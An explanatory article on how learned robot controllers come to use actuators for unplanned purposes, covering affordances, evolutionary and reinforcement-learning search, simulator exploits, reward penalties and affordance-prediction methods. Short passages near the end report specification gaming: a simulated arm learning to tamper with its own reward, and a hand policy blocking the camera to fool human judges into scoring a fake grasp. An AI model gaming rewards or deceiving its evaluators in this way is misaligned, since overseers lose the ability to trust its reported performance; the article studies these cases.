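# How robots come to use their actuators for purposes they were not designed for, and how to limit it

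## Actuators, designed functions and what counts as repurposing

A robot's actuators are the parts that turn a control signal into a physical effect, such as a motor that bends an elbow, a pump that feeds a suction cup, or a heater that melts glue. Engineers choose and size each part for a particular job. For most of the history of industrial robots, that job stayed fixed because a programmer wrote out the movements beforehand. Robots that run on learned or general-purpose AI generate their own movements, and some of these use a part in a way its designers never planned. For example, a humanoid with its hands full nudges a drawer shut with its hip, or an arm that cannot reach a toy picks up a stick and rakes it in. Such improvisation makes a robot more useful in a cluttered home or workshop, but it also brings hard edges and strong motors into contact with things, and sometimes people, that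 nobody considered when they judged the machine safe.

### The hardware and the policy

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the reference vocabulary for robot parts, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), and has a successor in draft. It defines a robot actuator as a mechanism that converts electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or other energy into motion. Engineers also use the word for pumps, heaters and anything else that turns a signal into an effect, and this wider sense suits the subject better. An end effector is the working part at the end of an arm, such as a gripper, a welding gun or a brush.

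Some of the entries define a device by its function. A gripper is an end effector "designed for seizing and holding". A robotic leg is a jointed mechanism that supports and propels the robot through intermittent contact with the surface it travels on, so using a leg to lift a dishwasher door falls outside that function. The entry for industrial robots is broader. It describes a reprogrammable "multipurpose manipulator", and it is hard to think of an arm movement that this would exclude.

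A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to how it moves its parts. Much current work on general-purpose robots uses policies called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ at time t contains camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles. The output Aₜ is a "chunk" of several future actions. A VLA takes most of its starting weights from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Further training on robot data teaches the VLA to output movements.

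Each of those actions is a short list of numbers. For an arm with seven joints and a simple gripper, the list can have eight numbers, one target for each joint and one for the gripper's opening. A hip motor receives a number in the same form whether the robot is climbing a stair or closing a drawer. That number doesn't specify the job engineers built the motor to do, and no term in the formula compares the movement with that job.

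Instructions rarely specify which part of a robot should do a task. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) formally treats an instruction as implying a goal state, and the task as complete when the world matches that state. For example, "Close the drawer" specifies that the drawer should end up closed, but not which part of the robot should close it.

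However, the vision-language model underneath a VLA has learned from a great deal of text about what brushes and grippers are for. In some designs, as Kadam and Parsa describe, a high-level model also writes a subtask in words, which may well mention a tool, and a low-level policy turns it into motion. The model's knowledge and the wording of the subtask can both influence the choice of movement, but neither stops the low-level policy from sending a command that uses the part in some other way.

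### Affordances and functional fixedness

What a thing makes possible is distinct from what it is for. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James J. Gibson used "affordance", a noun he had coined in the 1960s, for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on both the thing and the animal. A surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. One object also has many affordances at once. Gibson gives the example of a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum, whatever people call it.

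Unlike earlier psychologists, Gibson held that affordances do not change with an agent's needs. A postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to post. The same holds for robots. A drawer front affords pushing shut to any body that can bring a firm surface to the right height with enough force, and a humanoid's hip meets that condition even when its hands are free. Full hands only make the hip the best option available. Psychologists still disagree about what affordances are and how they work, according to *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blogger's rereading of the chapter. Roboticists mostly use a simple definition, an action that an object or body part makes possible for a given agent.

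People are often slow to notice affordances outside an object's usual function. The psychologist Karl Duncker called this functional fixedness and tested it with a puzzle. The participant gets a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table below. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it, which is easy to miss because the box is already being used to hold tacks. Children show no sign of the effect in tests at age five but have acquired it by age seven.

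A policy that learns purely by trial and error has no such history to overcome. One that learns from human examples may acquire a similar bias, since the examples mostly show tools in their ordinary use. There is some evidence for this in language models, which robots increasingly use as planners. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, including the GPT-5 family, on thousands of problems that call for an unusual use of an everyday object. Scores fell markedly when the required use was rare. These results resemble those seen in people, but the cause may be different.

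### The definition

Let E be the set of effects a robot can produce with a given part, in its current body and surroundings. Let D be the part's designed functions, the jobs for which its makers built it and assessed its risks. Repurposing occurs when the robot's controller produces an effect that is in E but not in D, and selected the movement to produce that effect.

E is usually far larger than D. To build their test, Qian and colleagues catalogued about 4,000 everyday entities, along with their parts and physical attributes, and recorded more than 150,000 possible uses, or about 37 per entity. A designer who tried to write down everything a robot's forearm could do would face a similar list.

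The last clause of the definition is important because a moving robot produces many effects that have no bearing on its task. A counterfactual test can show whether a movement was "selected for the sake of" its effect, without requiring a view about whether neural networks have intentions. The test is to remove the effect's contribution to the task and see whether the movement disappears too. For example, if the robot swings its hip at the drawer only when the drawer is open, the movement was selected to close the drawer, but if the hip swings out at that spot regardless, the push is a side effect of the robot's gait.

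D is harder to define because it depends on how finely the job is described. Hammering a peg with a gripper is ordinary use if the gripper is for "manipulating objects", but not if it is for holding parcels of up to two kilograms between two pads. Neither description is wrong. For safety purposes, it is sensible to use the description from the risk assessment, because it covers the contacts, loads and speeds that someone has considered.

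### Three kinds of repurposing

In the most visible cases, a robot uses one body part to do another's job, without any extra object. It may use a hip or a foot in place of a hand, or a closed gripper as a fist or a doorstop. The contact surface is often not shaped or padded for that purpose.

In other cases the novelty lies in a tool, either one that an installer bolted to the arm or one that the robot picked up. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) defines creative tool use as using tools beyond their intended purpose. In its experiments, robots pulled in a distant object with various sticks (including a selfie stick), scooped sweets from a bowl with whatever was at hand, and stepped up on boxes or crates to reach a high shelf. The robot varies a familiar tool in simulation, changing its length, tip angle or mass one at a time, to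 find out which properties the task depends on. An angled head, for example, matters for pulling an object but not for weighing down paper. The gripper is used as designed in these experiments, while the selfie stick is repurposed. While the robot holds the stick, it works as an extension of the arm, which is how Gibson described a club or a rake.

A by-product can also become the useful output. Motors vibrate, hum and get warm, and designers usually treat all three as waste. In hypothetical cases, a controller could shake a joint to free powder stuck in a funnel, or rest a warm motor housing against something frozen. *From Dishwashing to Dishwasher Cooking*, by Cardinale and Runde, describes a similar documented case in which people cook food in an unaltered dishwasher. The parallel is loose because a dishwasher needs its heat to wash, but the cooks use that heat for a different purpose.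 By-product uses are easy to overlook in a robot because the arm hardly moves, so a record of its movements may show almost nothing.

### Malfunction, misuse and generalisation

A part malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. In terms of the two sets, something in D is no longer in E, as when the gripper can no longer hold the cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word "malfunction" only seems to fit failures of a thing's proper function. If a humanoid tries to shut the drawer with its hip and misses, the hip has not malfunctioned, because shutting drawers was never its job. A monitor that looks for faults by comparing each joint's motion with its command would not detect one during a repurposed movement, since the motors are following their commands. Malfunction and repurposing can still occur together, as when a robot whose right gripper has jammed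 starts to push things with its elbow.

In deliberate misuse, a person chooses both the part and the job, as when someone orders a robot to break a window with its gripper. *Knowledge of artefact functions* traces the idea of "improper" use to a division of labour in which designers tell users how they ought to use an artefact. If someone asks for a clear floor and the robot shoves the furniture around with its forearm, the person didn't choose the forearm or the shoving. Many instructions fall in between, such as "use your foot if you have to", and the person then shares responsibility for the choice with whoever supplied the policy.

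Ordinary generalisation means doing the same job with a new object. A gripper that picks up a mug of an unfamiliar shape is still seizing and holding. The stick experiments involve both generalisation and repurposing. Akbulut and colleagues start with a robot that can already pull with one tool and look for substitutes. Switching to another stick is a modest generalisation of the arm's known skill, but pulling is an entirely new job for a selfie stick. A claim that a robot "repurposed" something should therefore name the part.

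### Whose intention counts

At least four parties have intentions about a robot's parts. The hardware designer decides what a joint can bear, and the model trainer decides which behaviour the policy learns. The installer, or integrator, fits the end effector and sets up the task, and the user makes requests. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), whose second part covers industrial robots at work, reflects this division. It classes a robot by itself as only partly completed machinery and applies to the whole application, including the workpieces and the task program. Its introduction lists designers, manufacturers, suppliers, integrators and users among those on whom safety depends. A company that trains a policy for other people's robots has to fit, imperfectly, under one of those headings.

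Philosophers have argued for decades over which intentions fix an artefact's function, or whether any do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main positions. Karen Neander holds that intention alone is enough, so a woman who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. Beth Preston distinguishes a thing's proper function, which comes from the history of why people keep making such things, from its function in some present system. Holding food is the proper function of plates, but they also work well under potted plants, which is a function of the second kind.

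In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) characterise artefacts as embedded in use plans, which are designers' plans for how the artefacts should be used. On their theory, a plan needs a justification that it will work, and somebody has to pass it on to users. A learned policy, by contrast, produces a way of using a part while the robot runs, without anyone having justified the use in advance or told the user about it.

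Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that an artifact's function is the effect for which people keep reproducing it. Eaton rejects makers' intentions as the basis of function because accidents shaped too many familiar products (Teflon came out of a failed attempt to make a refrigerant) and because a maker's goals do not become part of the object. On this view, functions can change over time. If customers come to like robots that shut drawers with their hips, and engineers keep the next model's hip broad and padded for that reason, shutting drawers will have become one of the hip's functions.

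Neander's view is the least useful for robot safety, because if a new intention immediately creates a function, no use falls outside a part's function and nothing counts as repurposing. Preston's distinction and Eaton's history both separate what people prepared a part for from what it is now doing. Tying D to the risk assessment does this too, and gives an engineer a document to check. But D then differs between parties, because each assesses different things. Intended use also has a legal meaning, which settles some disputes about D.

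### Two test cases

Suppose a humanoid learns to move from recordings of people and then shuts a drawer with its hip. (The American company Figure, which published *Introducing Helix 02*, has shown a robot doing this with its hands full, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.) The hardware designer built the hip to carry and propel the body, so by that standard the push is repurposing. The user wanted the dishes put away. The trainer's intention is harder to establish. A trainer who picked out clips of people bumping drawers shut intended the push, but one who gathered hours of recordings without watching them wanted human-like movement in general and got the push along with it.

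Repurposing depends on how a use relates to the part's designed function, so a use copied from people, such as shutting a drawer with a hip, can be repurposing just as an invented one can. If the company likes the result and puts it in a film, the push becomes something the company intends, but it stays outside D until somebody has also assessed what the hip does to a hand resting on the edge of the drawer.

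The cleaning brush is harder to classify. An arm scrubbing a floor pushes aside a toy in its path with its brush. Sweeping means pushing loose objects along, so moving the toy could be called generalisation. That depends on how the brush's maker described its function. If the description is "removing dirt from hard floors", it does not cover moving toys.

Under the counterfactual test, the contact was a side effect of cleaning if the arm would have followed the same path without the toy. If the arm leaves its path, gets behind the toy, pushes it clear and comes back, the controller has used the brush as a pusher, which is a case of a mounted tool doing another job. But if the installer had foreseen toys, tested the brush against objects of up to half a kilogram and written "clear small objects" into the task, the same push with the same motor commands would be a designed function of the application,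 even though the brush's manufacturer never considered it.

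## How trial-and-error search finds uses nobody planned

Trial-and-error search is the oldest way robots come to repurpose their actuators, and it requires no knowledge of tools or how people use them. A program tries motor commands, scores the results and keeps the commands that scored well. Researchers have done this with simulated bodies since at least the early 1990s, and later with real robots.

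### Try, score, keep

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, each a list of numbers such as the size and timing of every joint's swing. The program runs each controller on the robot, usually in simulation, and scores it with a "fitness function" that the researcher wrote, for example the distance walked before falling. It then copies the best scorers, changes the copies slightly at random, and runs those, repeating this for many rounds to produce controllers that nobody wrote.

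Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy, a neural network that proposes a movement for each joint. The training program adds random noise so that the robot moves slightly differently each time. After every step, the program receives a number called the reward from the robot's real or simulated surroundings. The program changes the network's weights to make a series of actions more likely if it earned more reward than predicted, and less likely if it earned less.

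Trial-and-error search uses a lot of practice. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on one laptop by running 2,048 copies of it at once. Each copy took 24 control steps between updates, at 50 steps a second, so each update used about 16 minutes of simulated practice across all the copies. The 13,500 updates used about 150 days in total.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, write the quantity that training maximises in its standard form:

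J(π) = 𝔼( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T )

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the length of the attempt, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over all chance events in the policy and its surroundings, and is unrelated to the set E of possible effects.

Each reward is normally a weighted sum of terms for things like speed, balance and energy use. J doesn't include D, a part's designed functions. If movements with the foot and the elbow earn the same total, J is the same for both, and if the elbow earns slightly more, training shifts towards the elbow. A designer can add a term that stands in for some of D, such as a penalty for touching the ground with a knee, but has to think of it first.

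When the reward leaves out a joint, the joint can end up jammed against its limit, as the waist of Bora's humanoid did. Bora had removed the waist penalty for training on rough ground, because it came from the settings for a different robot. The waist then sat against its 45° limit on every step. The rest of the reward still depends incidentally on the waist angle, and if it only rises, or only falls, across the joint's range, the best angle is at one end. The logged statistics were better than those of the policy that later corrected the fault, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of runs against 5.3%. It is doubtful whether a jammed waist counts as repurposing, but nobody would have had reason to check the waist from those numbers.

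### Walking on elbows

The best-known case comes from research on robots that keep going after damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, worked with a six-legged robot that had 18 motors and described each gait with 36 numbers. They wanted a library of gaits for the robot to fall back on if a leg broke, so they searched for the fastest gait of every type. They defined a type by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, in increments of 25%. With five possible values for each of the six feet, there were 5⁶, or 15,625, types.

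Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, generates random gaits, simulates them and works out which slot each belongs in. A gait goes into its slot if the slot is empty or if it is faster than the current occupant. The algorithm then picks an occupied slot at random, copies its gait, alters the copy, and tests and places it in the same way. It repeated this 40 million times over about two weeks. An altered gait can land in a different slot from its parent, so a good gait of one type often leads to a good gait of another.

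*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from the researchers involved, describes a search for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk. One slot in the search was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground, and the team assumed it would stay empty. When the search filled it, video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so the starting position did not count. The legs were arguably still used as legs, since they supported and propelled the body, but the elbow joints were used as feet.

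The library that gait came from was useful on the physical robot. When the researchers removed legs, shortened them or cut their power, the standard gait slowed to about 0.04 metres per second. The robot then tried other gaits from the library and typically settled on one within about a minute, after eight trials, reaching median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection, describes a similar later case in a simulated humanoid. Walking simulations normally end a run when the torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed that rule and searched for gaits with every possible share of foot contact. The humanoid immediately fell over and glided along on its hips, holding its torso and hands off the ground, with almost no contact from either foot. The height rule exists to save computing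 time and stabilize learning, but it had also prevented the humanoid from moving on its hips.

Neither collection can show how common such results are. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. One of their anecdotes suggests why unplanned solutions might turn up often. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled physical robots that had to drive to a light. In the textbook solution, the robot steers gently left and right, which requires a delicate balance between the wheels. Many robots spun their way to the light instead, and analysis showed that far more of the possible controllers produced spinning than gentle steering. Spinning also worked better at high motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

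### Disabled grippers and dead motors

In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues retell, Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the search found grasps and even a way to launch the box into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily.

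The search found a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the closed gripper near the box, and swept the gripper fast across the table. The box struck the fingers at the angle needed to force them apart, and they gripped it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

The arm's joints were repurposed to do the work of the finger motor, while the gripper was still used as designed, to hold a box. Disabling the finger motor had not removed its effect from the set E, since other actuators could still produce that effect through a collision. Anyone who plans to make a robot safe by switching off a part would need to check whether other parts can produce the same effect. It is less clear how well a real gripper would survive repeated blows of that kind.

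In an older case, from 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were training a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to reach points in mid-air, and training took five times as long as it had before. When they watched the arm, they found that a bug had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. The arm was using its elbow motor to turn instead, moving the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round a little each time. Because the arm eventually succeeded this way, the researchers almost missed the bug.

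### The evolved radio

In another well-known case the search ran on physical hardware throughout. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Conventional oscillators take their timing from a capacitor. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, but no capacitors. A computer set the switches for each candidate circuit, measured its output and calculated a score:

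fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

In this formula, *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. *f_min* and *f_max* are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds, so their ratio rewards steadiness. The last bracket rewards closeness to 25 kHz. Below 60 Hz, only *a* counted towards the score. Layzell included *a* because networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and the search never got started without some reward for any output, even noise.

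Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some of the high-scoring circuits were producing a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch with very high resistance, acted as an aerial.

The radio came from repurposing circuit parts rather than an actuator, since board tracks are meant to carry current between components. The same process put the six-legged robot on its elbows. A program varied a physical system and kept what scored well, and the score did not account for what any part was meant to do. Two milliseconds of fairly steady signal scored the same whether the circuit had generated it or picked it up from the room.

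Even the successful oscillators relied on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulated copy did not oscillate, although it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. A use that exploits real physics can therefore still be fragile, and may fail when the robot moves to another room.

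### Simulator bugs and real physics

Most robot training happens in simulators, which contain errors. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of jointed blocks and simple neural networks that drove the joints. The creatures exploited both the simulator's errors and the physics it simulated correctly. Lehman and colleagues report that some swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated motion in time steps and fast movement made the resulting errors add energy. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. No physical body could do either, and repairing the simulator stopped both.

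When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, they evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. A tall, rigid body would also fall in the real world, so a more accurate simulator would not have prevented this. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

Current simulators still contain bugs of the first sort. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, a 2026 audit of simulated robot benchmarks, tested more than ten recent robot models and found frequent cases in which the policy placed an object correctly and the simulator then threw it out. In one case, a can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step while the robot wasn't touching it. That bug made a good policy look bad, but a search that rewarded object speed could have exploited it. The audit's software records every physics step, flags objects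 that move faster than contact or gravity can explain, and reruns the episode with one simulation setting changed.

Another check is to run the finished policy in a second simulator. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a humanoid policy trained purely by reinforcement learning completed its course in the original simulator, but in a more detailed simulator from the robot's manufacturer it climbed a 10° ramp in 85% of attempts and a 14° ramp in none. A policy can do even worse in the second simulator when the first is a neural network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that every neural network simulator its team trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in a conventional physics model.

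A policy that fails to transfer from simulation to a real robot has not necessarily exploited a bug. It may have depended on inaccurate details of the simulation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) explains that simulated motors differ from real ones in their response and delays, and that inaccurate models of ground contact make walking policies perform worse.

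For a robot's maker, simulator bugs are a smaller worry than uses that depend on real leverage, friction or momentum. A behaviour that depends on a bug fails the first time it runs on hardware, but the other uses can still work. Better simulators will probably increase the share of discovered uses that work on real robots. For example, *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) matches simulated stiffness, damping and delays to measurements from a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, and varies the friction and softness of the floor during training. A movement that scores well under all those conditions has a good chance of working in a real room, even if nobody intended it.

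### What designers change

Unplanned contacts are still common enough that designers routinely penalize them in the reward. The four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) scraped its calves along the ground when it walked backwards, and in earlier training runs its joints had hit their limits. Its designers added penalties for thigh and calf contact, and a large penalty for reaching a joint limit. The contact penalties stopped the scraping and made the robot more stable.

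*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) tested such terms on a humanoid by removing them. Removing either the reward for foot height or the one for avoiding stumbles made the robot move faster, but its feet hit the ground with spikes of force that could have damaged it. With both terms, the force of each step was moderate and spread over a longer time.

Some teams penalise whole classes of contact. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* penalises any contact above 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, on parts of the body other than the extremities. This crudely writes D into the reward by assuming that only the hands and feet are meant for touching things.

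That assumption does not suit every task. He and colleagues point out that a humanoid lying on its back may need to push against the ground with parts other than its feet, and nobody knows in advance which contacts will work best. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewarded height, upright posture and standing on both feet, with very weak limits on speed and effort. It produced a way to get up in under a second, which was too fast to be safe on the real robot. The researchers then slowed this motion to eight seconds and trained a second policy to follow it on varied ground and from varied starting positions, with strong penalties for jerky or fast movement.

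The second policy, combined with a separately trained policy for rolling over, let a physical G1 get up from its back or front on six types of terrain, including grass slopes and snow. The manufacturer's hand-written routine worked only from the back and on flat ground. In training the second policy, He and colleagues had kept the unplanned contacts but limited how fast and how hard the robot made them.

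In other cases designers see no reason to intervene. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model that had already learned from demonstrations. The robot had previously moved a can to a pot by grasping it, but after this extra training it pushed the can there instead. The team named the effect "pushcut" and presented it as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce actions absent from the demonstrations. The same training raised the success rate from 17.3% to 91.7% for a model that had started with only one demonstration per task. Pushing is as good as lifting if only the can's final position counts, but it could spill a can that is open and full.

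Unlike a safety filter, which changes a forbidden command before it reaches the motor, a penalty only lowers the score, so training will still favour a contact that adds more reward than the penalty removes. Bora works through the arithmetic for a humanoid that should stand still but creeps forward. The reward for standing still was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the drift speed and σ is 0.5. This curve is flat at the top, so a drift of 0.2 metres per second still earned 85% of the maximum. If drifting makes balance even slightly easier, and this benefit grows in proportion to v, it outweighs the lost reward at low speeds.

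To reduce the drift, Bora subtracted another penalty, λ|v|, which is proportional to speed. This works if λ is larger than the reward that drifting gains per unit of speed near zero. With λ set to 1.5, drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. A contact penalty similarly has to exceed the reward the policy gains from the contact, which designers rarely know beforehand.

Sometimes the reward is not the problem. Bora also wanted the humanoid to lift one foot, but it kept both feet down. The training program made the exercise harder whenever the average error across all joints stayed below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by 59° (about 1 radian), but the average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the exercise still got harder. Seven changes to the rewards, starting positions and exploration did not help. The target pose was impossible because it put the robot's centre of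 mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Once Bora had corrected the pose and sent it directly to the joints, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout the motion.

A human judge used in place of the formula can be fooled. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to block the view by placing the hand between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

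A period of normal behaviour is also weak evidence that a reward has no such loophole. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that could tamper with its own reward by holding its tip in a particular region. The arm was very unlikely to discover this by moving at random, but in some episodes its legitimate target happened to lie inside the region. After one such episode, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to tamper with the reward.

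## How robots predict what an object or body part can do

Trial-and-error search takes too much practice for a robot to start over with every new object. A robot in a kitchen has to predict, before it moves, what it could do with the objects in front of it and with its own body. Methods differ in what they base the prediction on and in how well they work on objects the robot has never handled.

One example, with invented numbers, can show the differences. A robot arm has to put a wooden block into a bowl. The block is 10 centimetres wide and the gripper opens only 8, so the arm can push the block but can't pick it up. A hand brush and a dustpan lie within reach, and a glass of water stands next to the bowl.

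### Counting the robot's own trials

The most direct method is to let the robot try things and count what happens. Osório, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Mixture Models for Affordance Learning using Bayesian Networks*, explain the basic version. The robot starts with a few preset actions, such as grasping, tapping and touching. Its software sorts objects into groups by size, shape and colour, and sorts effects into groups too, for example by how fast an object moves after contact. It then estimates each probability from counts:

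P(effect | object, action) = N(effect, object, action) / N(object, action)

The bar means "given", and N is the number of trials that fit the description. The software stores these probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which. The network can be used to infer any one of the three from the other two. For example, it can suggest an action that would have a desired effect on a block, or infer what a person just did to a block from the effect.

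Suppose the arm has tried to grasp wide blocks 40 times and lifted one twice. Its estimate for lifting this block is 2/40, or 0.05. It has never used the dustpan, so its estimate for that is whatever its programmers assumed at the start. Pushes moved a wide block in 36 of 40 trials, which gives 0.9, so the arm would probably push, even though a pushed block stops at the bowl's rim.

Sorting things into groups also causes errors. If the boundary between small and large balls is a radius of 5 centimetres, a ball measured at 4.9 counts as small, even though it could easily be a large ball that a noisy camera mismeasured. Osório and colleagues instead gave each object a probability of belonging to each group. In simulated tests with noisy sensors and a small network, this cut the error in the learned probabilities by 58.5% with 300 trials and by 84.6% with 3,000. With a more realistic network,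 which had 125 free parameters to learn, the method did worse than simple sorting with 300 trials and needed 10,000, a lot for a physical arm to perform, to cut the error by 43.1%.

In *Learning at the Ends*, Saponaro, Vicente and colleagues (2018) extended such a model to tools by adding a variable for whatever touches the object: P(effect | manipulator, object, action). Their robot, a child-sized humanoid called iCub, pushed, pulled and tapped a pear and a Lego piece with its hand straight, bent or arched. The software described each hand posture by features of its outline, such as roundness and the number of hollows, and could describe a tool the same way.

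A model trained only on the hand then predicted where objects would go when the iCub used a stick, a hook or a rake. It was right 53% of the time, against 58% for a model trained on the tools and 4% for random guessing. But it too often classed the stick as suitable for pulling, doing so in 54% of views, although pulling with a stick hardly moves anything. A model trained on the tools did so in 15%. One reason may be that the software reduced each outline to two numbers and recorded only whether each was high or low, so it could distinguish only four kinds of manipulator.

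A model of this kind would predict that either the brush or the dustpan can move the block sideways. It could not predict that the dustpan would get the block into the bowl, because it predicts only movements across the table.

### Recognising a tool by its likeness to a limb

*A framework for tool cognition in robots without prior tool learning* (Tee, Cheong and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from a task the robot can already do with its bare limbs. The software looks for an object that resembles the limb in the posture used for that task, and plans how to grasp the object. The robot then uses the same controller, adjusted for the tool's size and shape. It needs no practice with tools and no demonstrations of tool use. Ganesh, one of the team, gives the human parallels in *Teaching Robots to Improvise (Using Tools)*: a hammer resembles a fist and an arm, pliers resemble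 fingers, and a plate resembles a palm.

The method covers only what Ganesh calls Category 1 tools, which do something the body can do, using the same movement. Category 2 tools, such as car jacks, also do something the body can do, but they require very different movements. Category 3 tools, such as chainsaws, do things the body cannot. Robots still have to learn to use Category 2 and 3 tools by practice or by watching others.

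The arm in the example can push with the side of its closed gripper. The long wooden back of the brush has a similar shape, so an arm using this method would choose the brush and push the block up against the bowl. It would not recognise the dustpan as a way to lift the block, because no part of a two-fingered gripper can slide under the block. A humanoid with a flat hand could recognise the dustpan as a larger palm.

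Judging an object by its likeness to others also misses properties that a camera cannot capture. A*STAR, the Singapore research agency where several of the team worked, gives the example of a hammer's weight.

### Scoring a fixed list of skills

Language models added knowledge of what people usually do with things, but they also proposed steps that a particular robot could not carry out. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a model might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there is none in the room. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built at Google and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by multiplying two probabilities for every skill on a fixed list:

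score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill succeeds from here)

The first probability is how likely the language model is to continue the instruction with that skill's description. The second comes from a value function, a network that predicts future reward. Training gives a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the predicted reward is also the predicted chance of success. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the text and scores the skills again.

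For the block, the scores might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next step | Succeeds from here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the block | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Push the block with the brush | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Scoop up the block with the dustpan | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |

SayCan would choose the dustpan only if someone had trained a scooping skill and added it to the list. Otherwise it would choose the brush, and the block would again end up against the rim.

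Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It picked a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. The language model caused 65% of the errors, and wrong estimates of success caused the other 35%.

### Planning with a language model

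RoboTool, described in *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 instead of trained estimates of success. Its input was a written description of the scene, with each object's position, size and physical properties, and the robot's limits. Four components, each a separate use of GPT-4, then worked in sequence. The Analyzer picked out the facts that determine whether the task is feasible, the Planner wrote the steps, the Calculator worked out target positions, and the Coder turned everything into a program.

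In the example, the Analyzer would report that the block is 2 centimetres wider than the gripper's opening. The Planner would probably propose using the dustpan, and the Calculator would compute where to place its front edge. Unlike SayCan, RoboTool would not need a ready-made scooping skill, because it can build one from basic commands such as closing the gripper and moving to a position.

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks that were impossible without a tool. In one, an arm hooked a milk carton with a hammer, and in another a four-legged robot pushed a surfboard across the gap between two sofas. RoboTool succeeded in 87% of simulated runs and 77% of real ones, while the Coder alone succeeded in 7% of simulated runs. The Analyzer also reduced needless tool use. Without it, the four-legged robot tended to fetch the surfboard even when it could have walked across the gap.

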